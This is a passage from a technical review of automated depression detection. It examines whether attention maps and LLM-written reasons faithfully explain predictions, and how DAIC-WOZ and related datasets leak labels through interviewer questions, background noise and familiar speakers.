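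An expert marked the sentences relevant to depressed mood. In the ordinary model, the top 10% of sentences by attention contained 13% of the marked ones, and the top half contained 52%. Random choice would find 10% and 50%, so the model's attention was hardly better than chance at finding what the expert considered relevant. Masking raised these figures to 17% and 62%, and deleting the most attended sentences then changed the predictions more than it did without masking.

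Attention may correctly show which sentences the model used even when an expert would have chosen others. In a sample interview, one of the ordinary model's top three sentences was a statement that the patient was eating normally. Normal appetite is a sensible reason for a lower score, although Prakrankamanant and colleagues present such choices as poor explanations. Masking also produces a model with different weights. That model may be a better one to explain, but its attention map does not explain the ordinary model's predictions.

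### The dispute over attention

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention explains predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, proposed that if it does, attention should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the attention should change the prediction.

They tested both on tasks such as classifying film reviews and finding diagnoses in hospital notes. With recurrent networks, attention and gradients agreed weakly. Kendall's tau between them averaged 0.37 for film reviews, about 0.4 for notes on diabetes and about 0.1 for messages about sport. With a simpler network that processes each word separately, tau was between 0.65 and 0.81 on the classification tasks. This supports the idea that the weak agreement is largely due to mixing words together before attention.

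For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept a trained network fixed and altered its attention weights. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste", but the researchers found other weights that emphasised "was" and gave practically the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output for that review by a median of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. They argue that if two quite different sets of weights give the same prediction, readers cannot take either set as showing which words were responsible.

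Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted that the correlations were weak but rejected the argument from altered weights. A network learns the parameters that compute its attention together with the rest of the model, so the model would not have produced the weights that someone substitutes afterwards. Film reviews in the data average 179 words, and many different sets of 179 weights can give the same output. They argued that another possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

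They also proposed four tests of whether attention is informative:

- **Equal weights.** They trained models that had to weight every word equally. F1 fell from 0.78 to 0.71 on the diabetes notes but hardly changed on news articles. As they put it, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".
- **Retraining.** They trained eight models from different random starts to see how much attention varies anyway. For patients without diabetes, it varied a lot.
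- **Reusing the weights.** They gave the learned weights to a simple model that processes each word alone. On the diabetes notes, its F1 was 0.75 with these weights, 0.70 when it learned its own and 0.40 with equal weights.
- **A trained rival.** They trained complete models to copy the original predictions while using different attention. Such models exist, though their attention differed less than Jain and Wallace's altered weights did. Most of the rival weights were poor guides for the simple model.

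Learned attention contains information about which words are useful, but a model with different attention can make the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention's value as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and they advise caution to anyone looking for a single faithful explanation.

Later work has not settled the matter. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions the use of attention to get faithful importance scores for words when input attribution methods exist for that purpose. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) ran experiments with people on tasks where attention agreed with other importance measures, and concluded that it was still unsuitable for increasing their trust and reliance. Trust is a different standard from faithfulness, since a faithful explanation of a bad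 model should reduce trust. A survey, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), predicts that the debate will continue.

None of these experiments used depression data, but they give reasons to be careful with it. MDHAN and the model behind the masking method both place a recurrent network before the attention layer, the arrangement that did badly in Jain and Wallace's correlations. DAIC-WOZ has only 107 training interviews, compared with 7,734 training documents in the diabetes task, so attention could vary even more between training runs. If no particular word shows that a disease is absent, attention maps for people classified as healthy may be mostly arbitrary.

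The equal-weights test would take little compute on any depression model with attention. If accuracy stayed the same, there would be little point in publishing the attention maps. If it dropped, researchers could retrain the model several times and report only the answers that keep their high weights across runs.

### Signs, symptoms and disclosures

Explanations highlight words based on several kinds of evidence, including attention maps. In *Explainable Depression Symptom Detection in Social Media*, Bao, Pérez and Parapar (2023) used sentences marked by human annotators to train language models to copy out the phrases in a Reddit post that indicate a symptom. In *DepressLLM*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2025) had a language model list the phrases that influenced its estimate of a person's PHQ-9 score. They applied the model to spoken memories, daily voice diaries and the DAIC-WOZ interviews.

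| Kind of cue | Examples | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | "exhausted", "anxious", "worried" | Moon and colleagues, voice diaries |
| Positive emotion, towards "normal" | "I feel good", "no stress" | Moon and colleagues, voice diaries |
| Self-reference | "I", "myself" | *Hierarchical attention interpretation*, one video blog |
| Sleep | Difficulty sleeping; being unable to sleep and stressed about it | Moon and colleagues, DAIC-WOZ; Prakrankamanant and colleagues |
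| Self-dislike and numbness | "hate myself", "feeling numb" | Bao and colleagues |
| Withdrawal | Not wanting to meet anyone | Prakrankamanant and colleagues |
| Disclosure | Having no diagnosis of depression; not being in therapy | Moon and colleagues, DAIC-WOZ |

Negative emotion and poor sleep are the cues that recur most clearly. The evidence for first-person pronouns is weaker than their reputation suggests, because it comes mainly from studies that count words across groups of people, and the Korean study of bipolar depression did not find the effect. Hopelessness often appears because the researchers' instructions mention it. For example, *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) prompts a language model to consider hopelessness, worthlessness, sleep, appetite and energy, so the model may be repeating the prompt when it gives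 hopelessness as a reason.

These cues relate to the label in different ways. Frequent use of "I" or of gloomy words is a sign that a person shows without meaning to report a symptom. "I can't sleep" reports a symptom, much as a questionnaire answer does. "I was diagnosed with depression" is a disclosure of what a doctor has already concluded, so a model can use it without being able to recognise depression.

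On social media, disclosures can be even closer to the label. Moon and colleagues note that many social media datasets take their labels from keywords or from users' own statements about a diagnosis. The depressed users in Zogan and colleagues' data were also labelled from their tweets. If the tweets that produced the label stay in the data, a classifier can succeed by learning the labelling rule, and a faithful attention map would highlight those tweets.

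Moon and colleagues' results suggest that explicit statements make a large difference. Without training for the task, GPT-4.1, a general-purpose language model, had an AUC of 0.724 on people's happy and distressing memories but 0.875 on DAIC-WOZ, with a cut-off of 10. Their own model, trained on the memories, also did better on DAIC-WOZ (0.880) than on new people from the dataset it had trained on (0.835). DAIC-WOZ had the clearest separation between the phrases listed for depressed and non-depressed predictions, which Moon and colleagues attribute to its explicit language about symptoms. The interviews are also several times longer than the memories, which may explain part of the difference. Ellie asks about diagnoses and therapy, so even her follow-up questions can reveal whether a participant is depressed.

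Disclosures are legitimate evidence, and a doctor would use them. But screening is meant to find people without a diagnosis, who have none to disclose. To test how well a classifier would work for them, researchers could remove the word "depression" and every mention of diagnosis, therapy or medication, then retrain the model and compare its accuracy with the original's.

### How language models learn to give reasons

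A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. The order of the output therefore matters. Moon and colleagues trained DepressLLM to write a PHQ-9 score first, then a short explanation and then a list of significant phrases. The score does not even depend on a single written number. The system looks at the probability *p*(*s*) that the model gives to every possible score *s* and adds up those at or above the cut-off *d*:

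*P*(depression) = Σ *p*(*s*), for all *s* ≥ *d*

The model computes all these probabilities before it writes any explanation, so the explanation cannot have caused the score. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 in the 2026 study of AI mental health dialogue also puts the score first, followed by one or two sentences of reasoning.

An explanation the model writes after giving a score could still be accurate, because the model can draw on the same internal information about the transcript that produced the score. However, this is not guaranteed, because training rewards text that resembles the explanations in the training data and does not usually compare that text with the model's computation.

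In *MLlm-DR*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, LLaMA-3-8B, to score each item of a depression questionnaire from 0 to 3 and justify the score. They had no written justifications to train it on, so they used a larger model, GPT-4o, to generate them from the interview transcripts. The prompt included the participant's true score and asked for a concise and logical reason, so the small model learned from justifications written to fit known scores. If someone reported severe insomnia on the questionnaire but barely mentioned sleep in the interview, GPT-4o still had to justify a score of 3.

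The small model also learned to score from features of the voice and face, which the reasons do not cover because GPT-4o worked from the dialogue alone. If a flat voice raised the score, the written reason would probably still cite something the person said. It is unclear how often this happens. Removing the voice and face features reduced F1 on E-DAIC from 0.79 to 0.71, but a simpler version trained only on text reached 0.77.

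Zhang and colleagues trained the small model on two tasks at once, writing the reason and predicting the score through a separate output:

total error = error in the text + error in the score

They argue that this makes the reasons consistent with the scores. The formula compares the reason with GPT-4o's text and the score with the true score, but it has no penalty for a reason that contradicts the score. The reason and score will tend to agree when both are right, because both targets come from the same questionnaire answer, but the formula gives no particular reason to expect agreement when the score is wrong.

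Bao and colleagues compared two designs. In one, a single model classified a post and copied out the supporting phrases. In the other, one model classified the post and a separate model supplied the phrases. Averaged over five tests, the best version of each design had the same overlap with human annotators' phrases, 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the separate model had no access to the classifier's computation. Evidently, one cannot judge from agreement with annotators whether an explanation describes the classifier.

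### Whether the reasons affect the score

Several results suggest that written reasons can be separate from the prediction. Adding explanations to DepressLLM left its AUC almost unchanged: at a cut-off of 10, it was 0.834 with explanations and 0.835 without. This is consistent with the explanation being added to a finished prediction, though it doesn't show that the explanation is false. Two psychiatrists considered most of a small set of these explanations clinically appropriate, but they could judge only whether the explanations were plausible.

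DepressLLM's stated confidence was also a poor guide to its accuracy. When Moon and colleagues prompted the model to state its confidence, keeping only the high-confidence predictions made performance worse. Confidence calculated from the model's output probabilities for the scores worked much better. With a threshold of 0.95, the remaining predictions were 92.9% accurate, compared with 72.8% for all predictions.

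Readers can sometimes see that a model's reason contradicts its score. Before Zhang and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B, it wrote that one participant slept for eight hours but gave that participant a score of 2, which means trouble on more than half the days. A reason that fitted the score but had no influence on it would be much harder to detect.

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dep-LLM*, assume that fluent reasons are not equally trustworthy. Their system summarises an interview under five headings: family, work, mental state, medical history and an overall view. For each heading, a language model writes one reason for considering the person depressed, one for healthy and one for neutral, each with a score for how likely it is. The model thus produces 15 reasons for one person, many of which support opposite conclusions.

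To decide which reasons to rely on, Lyu and colleagues use the entropy *H* of the model's choice at each token. Entropy is low when one continuation is far more probable than the others. The confidence of a reason is the average over its tokens of

1 / (*H* + *ε*)

where *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The system adjusts these values across headings and labels and uses them to weight the final decision. In this design, the reasons do contribute to the diagnosis. But entropy measures how predictable the wording is, and stock phrases are predictable whether or not they are true. The formula also gives enormous weight to near-certain tokens. With a very small *ε*, a token with an entropy of 0.01 counts for 100 and one with an entropy of 1 counts for 1, so the average may depend largely on the endings of common phrases.

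The best evidence that written reasoning can influence a score comes from having the model write its reasoning before it gives the score. In *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought*, Chen (2026) asked three language models to rate depression severity in Reddit posts, either by giving only a label or by discussing the symptoms first. Chen turned off the models' hidden reasoning so that it would not affect the comparison. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on one dataset, discussing the symptoms first raised agreement with the human labels from 0.22 to 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It improved agreement in five of the six combinations of model and dataset and worsened it in the other.

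Writing the reasons changed the labels, but this doesn't show that the symptoms they mentioned caused the change. When the models answered directly, they rated many posts too severely, and reasoning generally made the two larger models more conservative. DeepSeek missed 16 of 56 severe posts when it answered directly and 42 when it reasoned first. A general shift towards milder labels could explain some of the gain. A more direct test would be to edit the written reasoning, for instance by removing the sentence about sleep, and have the model choose a label from the edited version.

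In Chen's third condition, the model marks each of nine diagnostic criteria as present, absent or unclear and supports every "present" with a quotation. A fixed rule then sets the label solely from the number of criteria marked present, which removes the doubt about the final step. On the dataset with four labels, no criteria means minimal depression, one or two mean mild, three or four mean moderate, and five or more mean severe. A clinician who disagrees with a criterion can cross it out and see the resulting label. The criteria were also far more stable than free reasoning when Chen repeated identical runs.

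The drawback of this rule is that people rarely mention five symptoms in one post. With it, DeepSeek's agreement with the human labels was 0.42, below the 0.50 for free reasoning. Even with thresholds fitted to labelled posts, it missed 49 of the 56 severe ones. At least 97.7% of the quotations from the two larger models appeared word for word in the post, but an accurate quotation shows only that the post contains those words. Classifying those words as, say, loss of interest is itself a prediction by a deep network, and it needs an explanation as much as the original score did.

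## Experiments with the interviewer's questions alone

Researchers can also test what a classifier relies on by withholding part of the input, retraining the model and measuring how well it does with the rest. For interviews, they can train the same kind of model twice, once on the participants' words alone and once on the interviewer's words alone. If the model trained on the interviewer's words still predicts who is depressed, those words must contain information about the label.

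The interviewer's questions can contain information about the participant because interviewers react to what they hear. In *SimSensei Kiosk*, DeVault, Artstein and colleagues (2014) describe developing Ellie with two human operators, one choosing her lines and the other controlling her gestures. The available lines included 87 interview questions, 26 requests to say more and 14 expressions of sympathy such as "I'm sorry". The wording was fixed to make participants' answers comparable, but the operator still decided what to say next. When DeVault and colleagues set out to automate the role, they found that operators seemed to decide when to ask for more based on what an answer implied. A transcript of Ellie's lines therefore partly reflects what the operator noticed about the participant.

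### Results on DAIC-WOZ

Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) ran this comparison in *DAIC-WOZ*, a paper named after the dataset. They trained two kinds of text model on the training interviews and tested them on the 35 development interviews, 12 of which were with depressed people. One was a graph network, which uses the words in an interview but not their order, and the other was a Longformer, a language model that can process long documents. The table gives the macro F1 scores.

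| Model | Participant's words | Ellie's words | Both versions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Longformer | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

The combined system labels someone depressed only if both versions do. Burdisso and colleagues used it to show how high a score they could reach by deliberately exploiting Ellie's lines. It scored 0.90, the best text-only result on the dataset at the time.

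With so few people, the graph network's three scores correspond to five, four and three mistakes. A difference of one person is too small to show that Ellie's words are a better source than the participants'. It matters more that they were about as good, even though Ellie used only 232 different words in the training interviews and the participants used 5,858. The difference was larger for the Longformer, with nine mistakes against five. Combining its two versions did worse than using Ellie's words alone, because requiring both to agree missed more of the depressed people.

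### How the graph network locates its keywords

The graph network represents every interview and every word as a node. A link between an interview and a word is strong if the word is frequent in that interview and rare in others. A link between two words is strong if they occur together more often than chance would predict. If *Ã* is the table of link strengths, rescaled so that nodes with many links do not dominate, the network computes

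*H*₁ = σ(*ÃH*₀*W*₀)

*Z* = softmax(*ÃH*₁*W*₁)

*H*₀ holds a starting vector for each node, *W*₀ and *W*₁ are learned weights, and σ is a simple non-linear function. Multiplying by *Ã* gives each node a weighted sum of the vectors of the nodes it links to. Softmax turns the result into two probabilities for each node, "depressed" and "not depressed", which sum to 1.

Only interviews have labels, so training directly corrects only their probabilities. But the network computes an interview's probability from the vectors of its words, so training also raises the probability of "depressed" for words that occur mainly in depressed people's interviews. Burdisso and colleagues called a word a keyword if its probability of "depressed" was above 0.5. They then drew a heat map with one column per interview, running from the beginning to the end of the conversation, and coloured the places where keywords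 were concentrated.

The colour for the participants' words was spread over the whole conversation in no clear pattern. Almost every interview with a depressed person had a narrow band of colour in Ellie's words, usually just after the halfway point, but far fewer of the other interviews did. Most of the bands fell where Ellie asks about past mental health problems.

These maps show where keywords occur but don't directly measure how much each passage contributed to a prediction. An experiment with the Longformer checks this more directly. The model scored 0.84 when trained and tested on only the second half of Ellie's lines, as high as with the whole interview. With only the first half, it scored 0.60. The halves differed less for the participants' words, with 0.73 for the second and 0.67 for the first.

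### How a "yes" changes the questions

In one of these bands, from interview 381, Ellie asks whether the participant has ever been diagnosed with depression. After a "yes", Ellie asks how long ago that was, whether the participant still goes to therapy and why they stopped. The network used only four questions from this passage to classify the participant, and the question about a diagnosis was not one of them. Ellie can ask anyone whether they have been diagnosed, but has a reason to ask "how long ago were you diagnosed" only if the answer is yes.

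The participant reports being diagnosed at about age ten, whereas the PHQ-8 covers the past two weeks. The follow-up questions therefore reveal a history of treatment, which may well be more common among people who are depressed now. That association would be enough to raise a model's score.

Replacing the operator with software does not remove the problem. *A Demonstration of Dialogue Processing in SimSensei Kiosk* (Morbini, DeVault and colleagues, 2014) describes the rules behind the automatic version of Ellie. Ellie asks 60 main questions in a mostly fixed order, but some depend on earlier answers. Software also rates the words of each answer as positive, negative or neutral, and a negative rating can trigger "I'm sorry". In an example from DeVault and colleagues, Ellie asks for more after an answer of less than four seconds. Ellie's lines therefore contain a rough summary of how negative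 and how short the answers were.

### The comparison on three datasets

Watawana and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 and extended it to ANDROIDS and E-DAIC. The table shows macro F1 scores. Those for ANDROIDS are averages over five rounds of training and testing, and those for the other two datasets were measured on the official development sets.

| Dataset | Model | Participant's words | Interviewer's words |
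|---|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS | Longformer | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| ANDROIDS | Graph network | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Longformer | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Graph network | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| E-DAIC | Longformer | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| E-DAIC | Graph network | 0.70 | 0.74 |

Using the interviewer's words gives a much higher score only for the Longformer on ANDROIDS. In the other five rows, the scores for the two sources are within 0.04 of each other. The Longformer's score of 0.73 from Ellie's words is well below the 0.84 that Burdisso and colleagues obtained on the same 35 interviews, so details of training can matter more than whose words the model receives.

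Watawana and colleagues chose each model's settings by its development score, so the test sets are a fairer measure. On the DAIC-WOZ test set, the Longformer did better with participants' words (0.68) than with Ellie's (0.53), the reverse of its development result. The graph network still did slightly better with Ellie's words (0.62 against 0.59), but both its scores had dropped from the development set, enough to put its participant-only version below the participant-only Longformer. On the E-DAIC test set, the Longformer scored 0.56 from Ellie's words and 0.40 from participants' words, which is about what a model would get by calling everyone healthy. The graph network was worse at identifying depressed people from Ellie's words than from participants' words (F1 of 0.33 against 0.47).

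Watawana and colleagues suggest that the reversal on DAIC-WOZ may mean that models that take meaning into account depend less on the shortcut. That is hard to reconcile with the design, because the interviewer-only Longformer has only Ellie's lines to depend on. Its low score means that what it learned from them did not generalise well to new people. The shortcut exists, but it is probably less reliable than the development scores suggest.

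Models not trained on these interviews predict depression less accurately from Ellie's lines. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) gave 11 general-purpose language models only Ellie's side of the DAIC-WOZ interviews and had them fill in the PHQ-8 for each participant. The median AUC was 0.59, just below the 0.60 Lin had predicted. When the models received the participant's words or the whole conversation, the median across all models and prompts was 0.75. The models were fairly small, with at most 21 billion parameters, and answered without written reasoning. A stronger model might infer more from a question such as "do you still go to therapy now?", but Lin's result suggests that most of the leak comes from learning which lines matter in this dataset.

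### Why ANDROIDS gives 0.98

A score of 0.98 corresponds to about two mistakes among 116 people, which is surprisingly good for a model that receives only the words of an interviewer instructed to speak as little as possible. Follow-up questions about therapy do not seem to explain the score, because the graph network's keywords were concentrated in questions about the person's family, work and past week.

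The amount of interviewer speech may be part of the explanation. According to Tao and colleagues, interviews with patients lasted 199 seconds on average, of which the patients' turns took up 176. Interviews with controls lasted 268 seconds, of which the controls' turns took up 208. That leaves about 22 seconds outside the participant's turns in each patient interview and 60 in each control interview. Watawana and colleagues treated all of this remaining time as the interviewer's, so the interviewer transcripts were probably much longer for controls. A model could have separated the groups partly by how much the interviewer said. Training a classifier on only the number of interviewer words would test this.

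The interviewer may also have treated the two groups differently. Unlike the patients, the controls were recruited by word of mouth, so the interviewer could easily have known which participants were patients. Knowing this, the interviewer might have asked patients different questions or ended their interviews sooner. The model would then be detecting the interviewer's knowledge of the diagnosis.

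### Errors in the automatic transcripts

DAIC-WOZ has manual transcripts of both speakers. ANDROIDS has none, and E-DAIC provides only the participant's side, so Watawana and colleagues used speech-recognition software to transcribe both speakers in these two datasets. The software's word error rate was 15.3% for the E-DAIC participants. The researchers could not measure the rate for the interviewer because they had no correct transcript to compare with.

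Some of the errors are easy to see in the published E-DAIC excerpts. One excerpt has Ellie saying "Thanks for watching!" in the middle of an interview about coping with emotions. This is a stock phrase from online videos, and the software probably produced it from audio with little or no speech. In another, Ellie asks "Do you feel like they're possessive?", and the participant replies that it is very useful. The real question was almost certainly whether therapy is useful. A third excerpt attributes "why did you stop" to the participant, although it is one of Ellie's standard follow-up questions.

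Systematic errors could explain a high score, but random errors could not, because they would make the interviewer's words less informative. If the software tends to invent phrases during silence, and depressed people leave longer silences, a phrase such as "Thanks for watching!" would be a sign of the participant's pauses. An interviewer-only model would then be using the participant's behaviour, though not their words. Errors in assigning speakers cause the opposite problem, because they put some of Ellie's revealing questions into the participant-only data. The DAIC-WOZ results avoid these difficulties and are the better evidence that interviewers' questions reveal the label.

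### Questions as context

Many researchers include the interviewer's words deliberately. Danylenko and Unold (2025), in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning*, found that 28 of 66 studies of depression severity on DAIC-WOZ did so, and another 17 were unclear about it. Only five of the 66 met the review's documentation standards, and among these, the studies that included the interviewer's words had the lowest errors. But those studies used text and the others used sound and video, so the interviewer's words may not explain the difference.

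There is good reason to include the questions, because "yes" or "not really" means nothing without the question before it. A clinician would not assess a patient from a transcript without the questions. DeVault, Georgila and colleagues (2013), in *Verbal indicators of psychological distress in interactive dialogue with a virtual human*, found that distressed and non-distressed people behaved differently at specific moments in the interview, which a model can hardly recognise without knowing what the interviewer asked. Some systems therefore model the two speakers separately and link them. *Psychologically-Grounded Graph Modeling for Interpretable Depression Detection* (2026) describes one by Agarwal and colleagues that represents questions and answers as two linked graphs.

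The experiments with the interviewer's words show that a model can predict the label from the questions, but they do not refute this argument, because a model that receives both sides might still use the questions mainly to interpret the answers. A higher score could come from either use. Researchers could separate the two by giving the model the answers and only those questions that Ellie asks everyone. Those questions would still show what a "yes" refers to, but their presence would no longer reveal anything about the participant. If most of the improvement remained, context would be the more likely explanation, and if it disappeared, the model had probably been relying on the follow-up questions.

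Another option is to keep the interviewer's timing and discard the words. Kang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?*, described each DAIC-WOZ interview by 24 measures of timing, such as the length of each speaker's turns and the delay before an answer. A simple classifier using them reached a macro F1 of 0.631 on the test set, the same as a language model given the participant's words. They left out Ellie's words because of the shortcut, but warn that the timing of the questions may still reflect which ones the operator chose. Morbini and colleagues report that the automatic Ellie speaks in pre-recorded clips. If the operator-controlled Ellie did too, each question always lasted the same time, so the length of Ellie's turns could partly reveal which questions were asked. Kang and colleagues propose repeating the experiment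 with only the participant's timing.

Removing the interviewer's words does not guarantee that a model relies on signs of depression. Watawana and colleagues conclude that participant-only models reflect genuine linguistic cues, because their keywords are spread over the whole conversation. But participants have a far larger vocabulary than Ellie, so their keywords would probably be more scattered anyway. The participant in interview 381 talks about seeing a therapist, a psychologist and a psychiatrist. A model given only participants' words can still learn that people who mention therapists are more often depressed.

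## Experiments with silence, familiar speakers and pooled recordings

An interview still contains shortcuts after researchers delete the interviewer's words. The recording also captures room noise and the speaker's distinctive voice. If researchers combine several datasets, the language and sound quality can reveal which dataset a recording belongs to. Any of these can help a model predict the label without using signs of depression.

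### Silence and the first second

If a classifier can predict a diagnosis from the parts of a recording in which nobody speaks, it must be using something other than speech. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) reports that a classifier using standard acoustic measures detected Alzheimer's disease with 87.6% accuracy from silent stretches of the Pitt corpus, a collection of English recordings. Features from a fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 network raised this to nearly 100%. On silence from a Mandarin dataset, the acoustic measures gave only about 50%. The recording conditions in the Pitt corpus evidently differed between patients and controls.

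In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) ran similar tests on five clinical speech datasets, including the 275 interviews of E-DAIC. They trained and tested a classifier made of small decision trees on three versions of each recording: the first second, the full recording, and all the stretches that speech-detection software classified as non-speech, joined together. They used about 80% of the speakers for training, which left about 55 people for testing. The first second contained no speech in 84% of the interviews, and in the others it often contained the interviewer's voice.

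The table shows E-DAIC results as weighted F1, which averages the two classes' F1 scores, giving more weight to the larger class. ComParE is a set of 6,373 acoustic measures.

| Features | First second | Non-speech | Full recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComParE | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| eGeMAPS | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| ComParE, after noise reduction | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
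| eGeMAPS, after noise reduction | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| wav2vec 2.0, after noise reduction | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Jouaiti and Ma reason that a classifier relying on signs of depression in speech should do better with a whole interview than with one second of near-silence. Because whole interviews often gave no better results, they suspect that the classifier used background noise, the microphone or some other feature of the recording.

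The depression scores are too low to support much of a conclusion. Of the 275 people in E-DAIC, 209 (76%) are not depressed. A model that always predicts "not depressed" has an F1 of 2 × 0.76 / (1 + 0.76) = 0.86 for that class and 0 for the depressed class. Its weighted F1 is therefore 0.76 × 0.86, or about 0.66. Five of the 18 scores in the table are lower than that.

Even 0.74 is not impressive. In a test group of 13 depressed and 42 non-depressed people, a classifier would score 0.74 if it found five of the depressed people and wrongly flagged six of the others. It would be right about 41 people, one fewer than a model that always answered "not depressed". When a classifier learns so little from a whole interview, cutting its input to one second can't lower its performance much.

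The matching scores are also odd. The first-second and full-recording scores are identical in five of the six rows for E-DAIC, but in only three of 24 comparisons on the other four datasets. When Jouaiti and Ma trained the classifier on first seconds and tested it on full recordings, using eGeMAPS, it again scored 0.75. Classifiers trained on such different inputs would normally disagree about a few of the 55 people, and each changed answer would move the score by a hundredth or two. A processing error that used the same audio in both conditions could produce this pattern, although the one row with different scores is evidence against this. Comparing the predictions person by person would show whether such an error occurred.

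The non-speech condition is more informative, but its input may still have contained speech. The software initially classed a sound as speech only if its confidence was at least 80%, so soft or unclear speech, sighs and breaths may have remained, and a soft voice is a recognised sign of depression.

Jouaiti and Ma's evidence is more convincing for a dataset of people who stutter. The dataset has no healthy controls, so they used wav2vec features of the non-speech parts to predict where each recording took place, and achieved an F1 of 0.89. Speech networks clearly pick up the acoustics of a room. A depression classifier could exploit this if researchers had recorded more of the depressed people in one room than in another, but the results for E-DAIC do not establish that this happened. A better test would repeat the experiment with many different splits of the data and compare the AUC with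 results from shuffled labels.

### Familiar speakers

Many speech classifiers are trained on short segments of interviews. If a researcher divides the segments at random, segments from the same person end up in both the training set and the test set. The model can then learn which label goes with which voice and repeat that label in the test. A speaker-independent split prevents this by keeping all of a person's segments in one set.

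Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, measured how much familiar speakers raise the accuracy. They removed Ellie's speech and the background silence from the 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews and joined every five consecutive utterances, which gave 6,545 segments. They then built two training sets of the same size:

1. They set aside 38 people and divided each person's segments in half. One half, 714 segments in all, became the test set.
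2. Training set A contained 5,117 segments from the other 151 people.
3. Training set B contained 4,403 of those segments and the remaining 714 segments from the 38 test people.

Models trained on either set were tested on the same data, so a difference in accuracy should come from whether the model had trained on the test speakers. The table gives four of the results. A "frozen" network keeps the weights it learned from general speech, while a "fine-tuned" one adjusts them to the new task. The last column shows how often a classifier correctly identified the speaker of a test segment when that speaker was also in the training set, compared with 2.6% by chance.

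| Model | Accuracy, new speakers | Accuracy, familiar speakers | Speaker identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, frozen | 54.06% | 76.75% | 95.94% |
| wav2vec 2.0, fine-tuned | 58.74% | 97.65% | 90.95% |
| wav2vec 2.0, all layers combined, fine-tuned | 70.31% | 98.31% | 94.96% |
| XLS-R with eGeMAPS, fine-tuned | 58.68% | 66.99% | 4.62% |

XLS-R is a multilingual version of wav2vec 2.0. The fine-tuned wav2vec model's accuracy fell by 39 percentage points, to 58.74%, when it was tested on people it had not trained on. One of the other models had an accuracy of 54.76% and an F1 of 0.7077 with both training sets, which is exactly what a model would get by giving every segment the more common label. The fine-tuned wav2vec model was only four points better than that. The best result for new speakers, 70.31%, suggests that speech contains some information about depression that carries over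 from one person to another, but it is the highest of 12 results, and the test included only 38 people.

Recognising speakers could explain most of the accuracy on familiar speakers. A model that identified the speaker of 91% of segments, gave that person's known label and guessed for the rest would be right about 95% of the time. The XLS-R model fits this explanation, since it could hardly identify anyone and gained only eight points from familiar speakers. But it differs from the other models in several ways, so comparing it with them is weaker evidence than comparing the two training sets.

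The models may have recognised more than the voice. Each person in DAIC-WOZ gave one interview, so training and test segments from the same person also shared a microphone position, a room, any background noise, and the person's mood and speaking style that day. Yeh and colleagues attribute the gain to speaker identity, but their experiment can't separate the effect of a familiar voice from that of a familiar session. To separate the two, researchers would need several recordings of each person, made on different days.

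Such recordings would also represent clinical practice better. Yeh and colleagues present training set B as a simulation of repeated diagnosis, in which a clinic already has recordings of a returning patient. But that patient returns on another day and may have recovered. A classifier that had learned to associate the patient's voice with depression would still label the patient depressed.

Yeh and colleagues cite speech systems with accuracies of 93.9% and 96.5% on benchmarks such as DAIC-WOZ, and suspect that many results above 90% depend on testing models on speakers they heard in training. They did not rerun those systems, but their own results show that such accuracies are easy to reach this way. A reader should therefore check how the researchers split the data before asking which behavioural cue explains a model's accuracy. If a model has learned to recognise people, a faithful attribution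 map will highlight whatever makes their voices distinctive, such as an unusual pitch, which a psychiatrist could easily mistake for a sign of depression.

### Training a network to ignore identity

Instead of changing the split, researchers can try to remove information about identity from the network. Ravi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Step Towards Preserving Speakers' Identity While Detecting Depression Via Speaker Disentanglement*, did this partly to protect patients' privacy. They gave a depression network a second output that names the speaker, and trained it to minimise

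total error = depression error − *λ* × speaker error

Because of the minus sign, if two sets of internal vectors predict depression equally well, training favours the set that makes speakers harder to tell apart. The constant *λ* controls the strength of this preference. In a common version of the method, which Yeh and colleagues used, a separate part of the network is trained to identify the speaker while the encoder is trained to make that harder. This is called adversarial training because the two parts have opposite training objectives.

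Ravi and colleagues tested the method on DAIC-WOZ's 35 development interviews, whose speakers were not in the training set. The table shows macro F1 and the J-ratio, a measure of how well the network's internal vectors separate the speakers.

| Input | F1 before | F1 after | J-ratio before | J-ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram | 0.619 | 0.646 | 4.81 | 4.60 |
| Raw audio | 0.646 | 0.660 | 2.17 | 1.84 |
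| wav2vec 2.0 features | 0.686 | 0.692 | 1.56 | 1.52 |

Every F1 score rose slightly, though Ravi and colleagues chose the value of *λ* that performed best. The J-ratios also changed little, so most of the information about identity remained. The gains were similarly small in CONVERGE, a much larger Mandarin dataset of women, where the researchers tested 507 speakers. For raw audio, the J-ratio there fell from 302 to 75, and F1 rose from 0.829 to 0.857. Removing much of the speaker information therefore did not hurt performance in that case, which suggests that the network did not need it.

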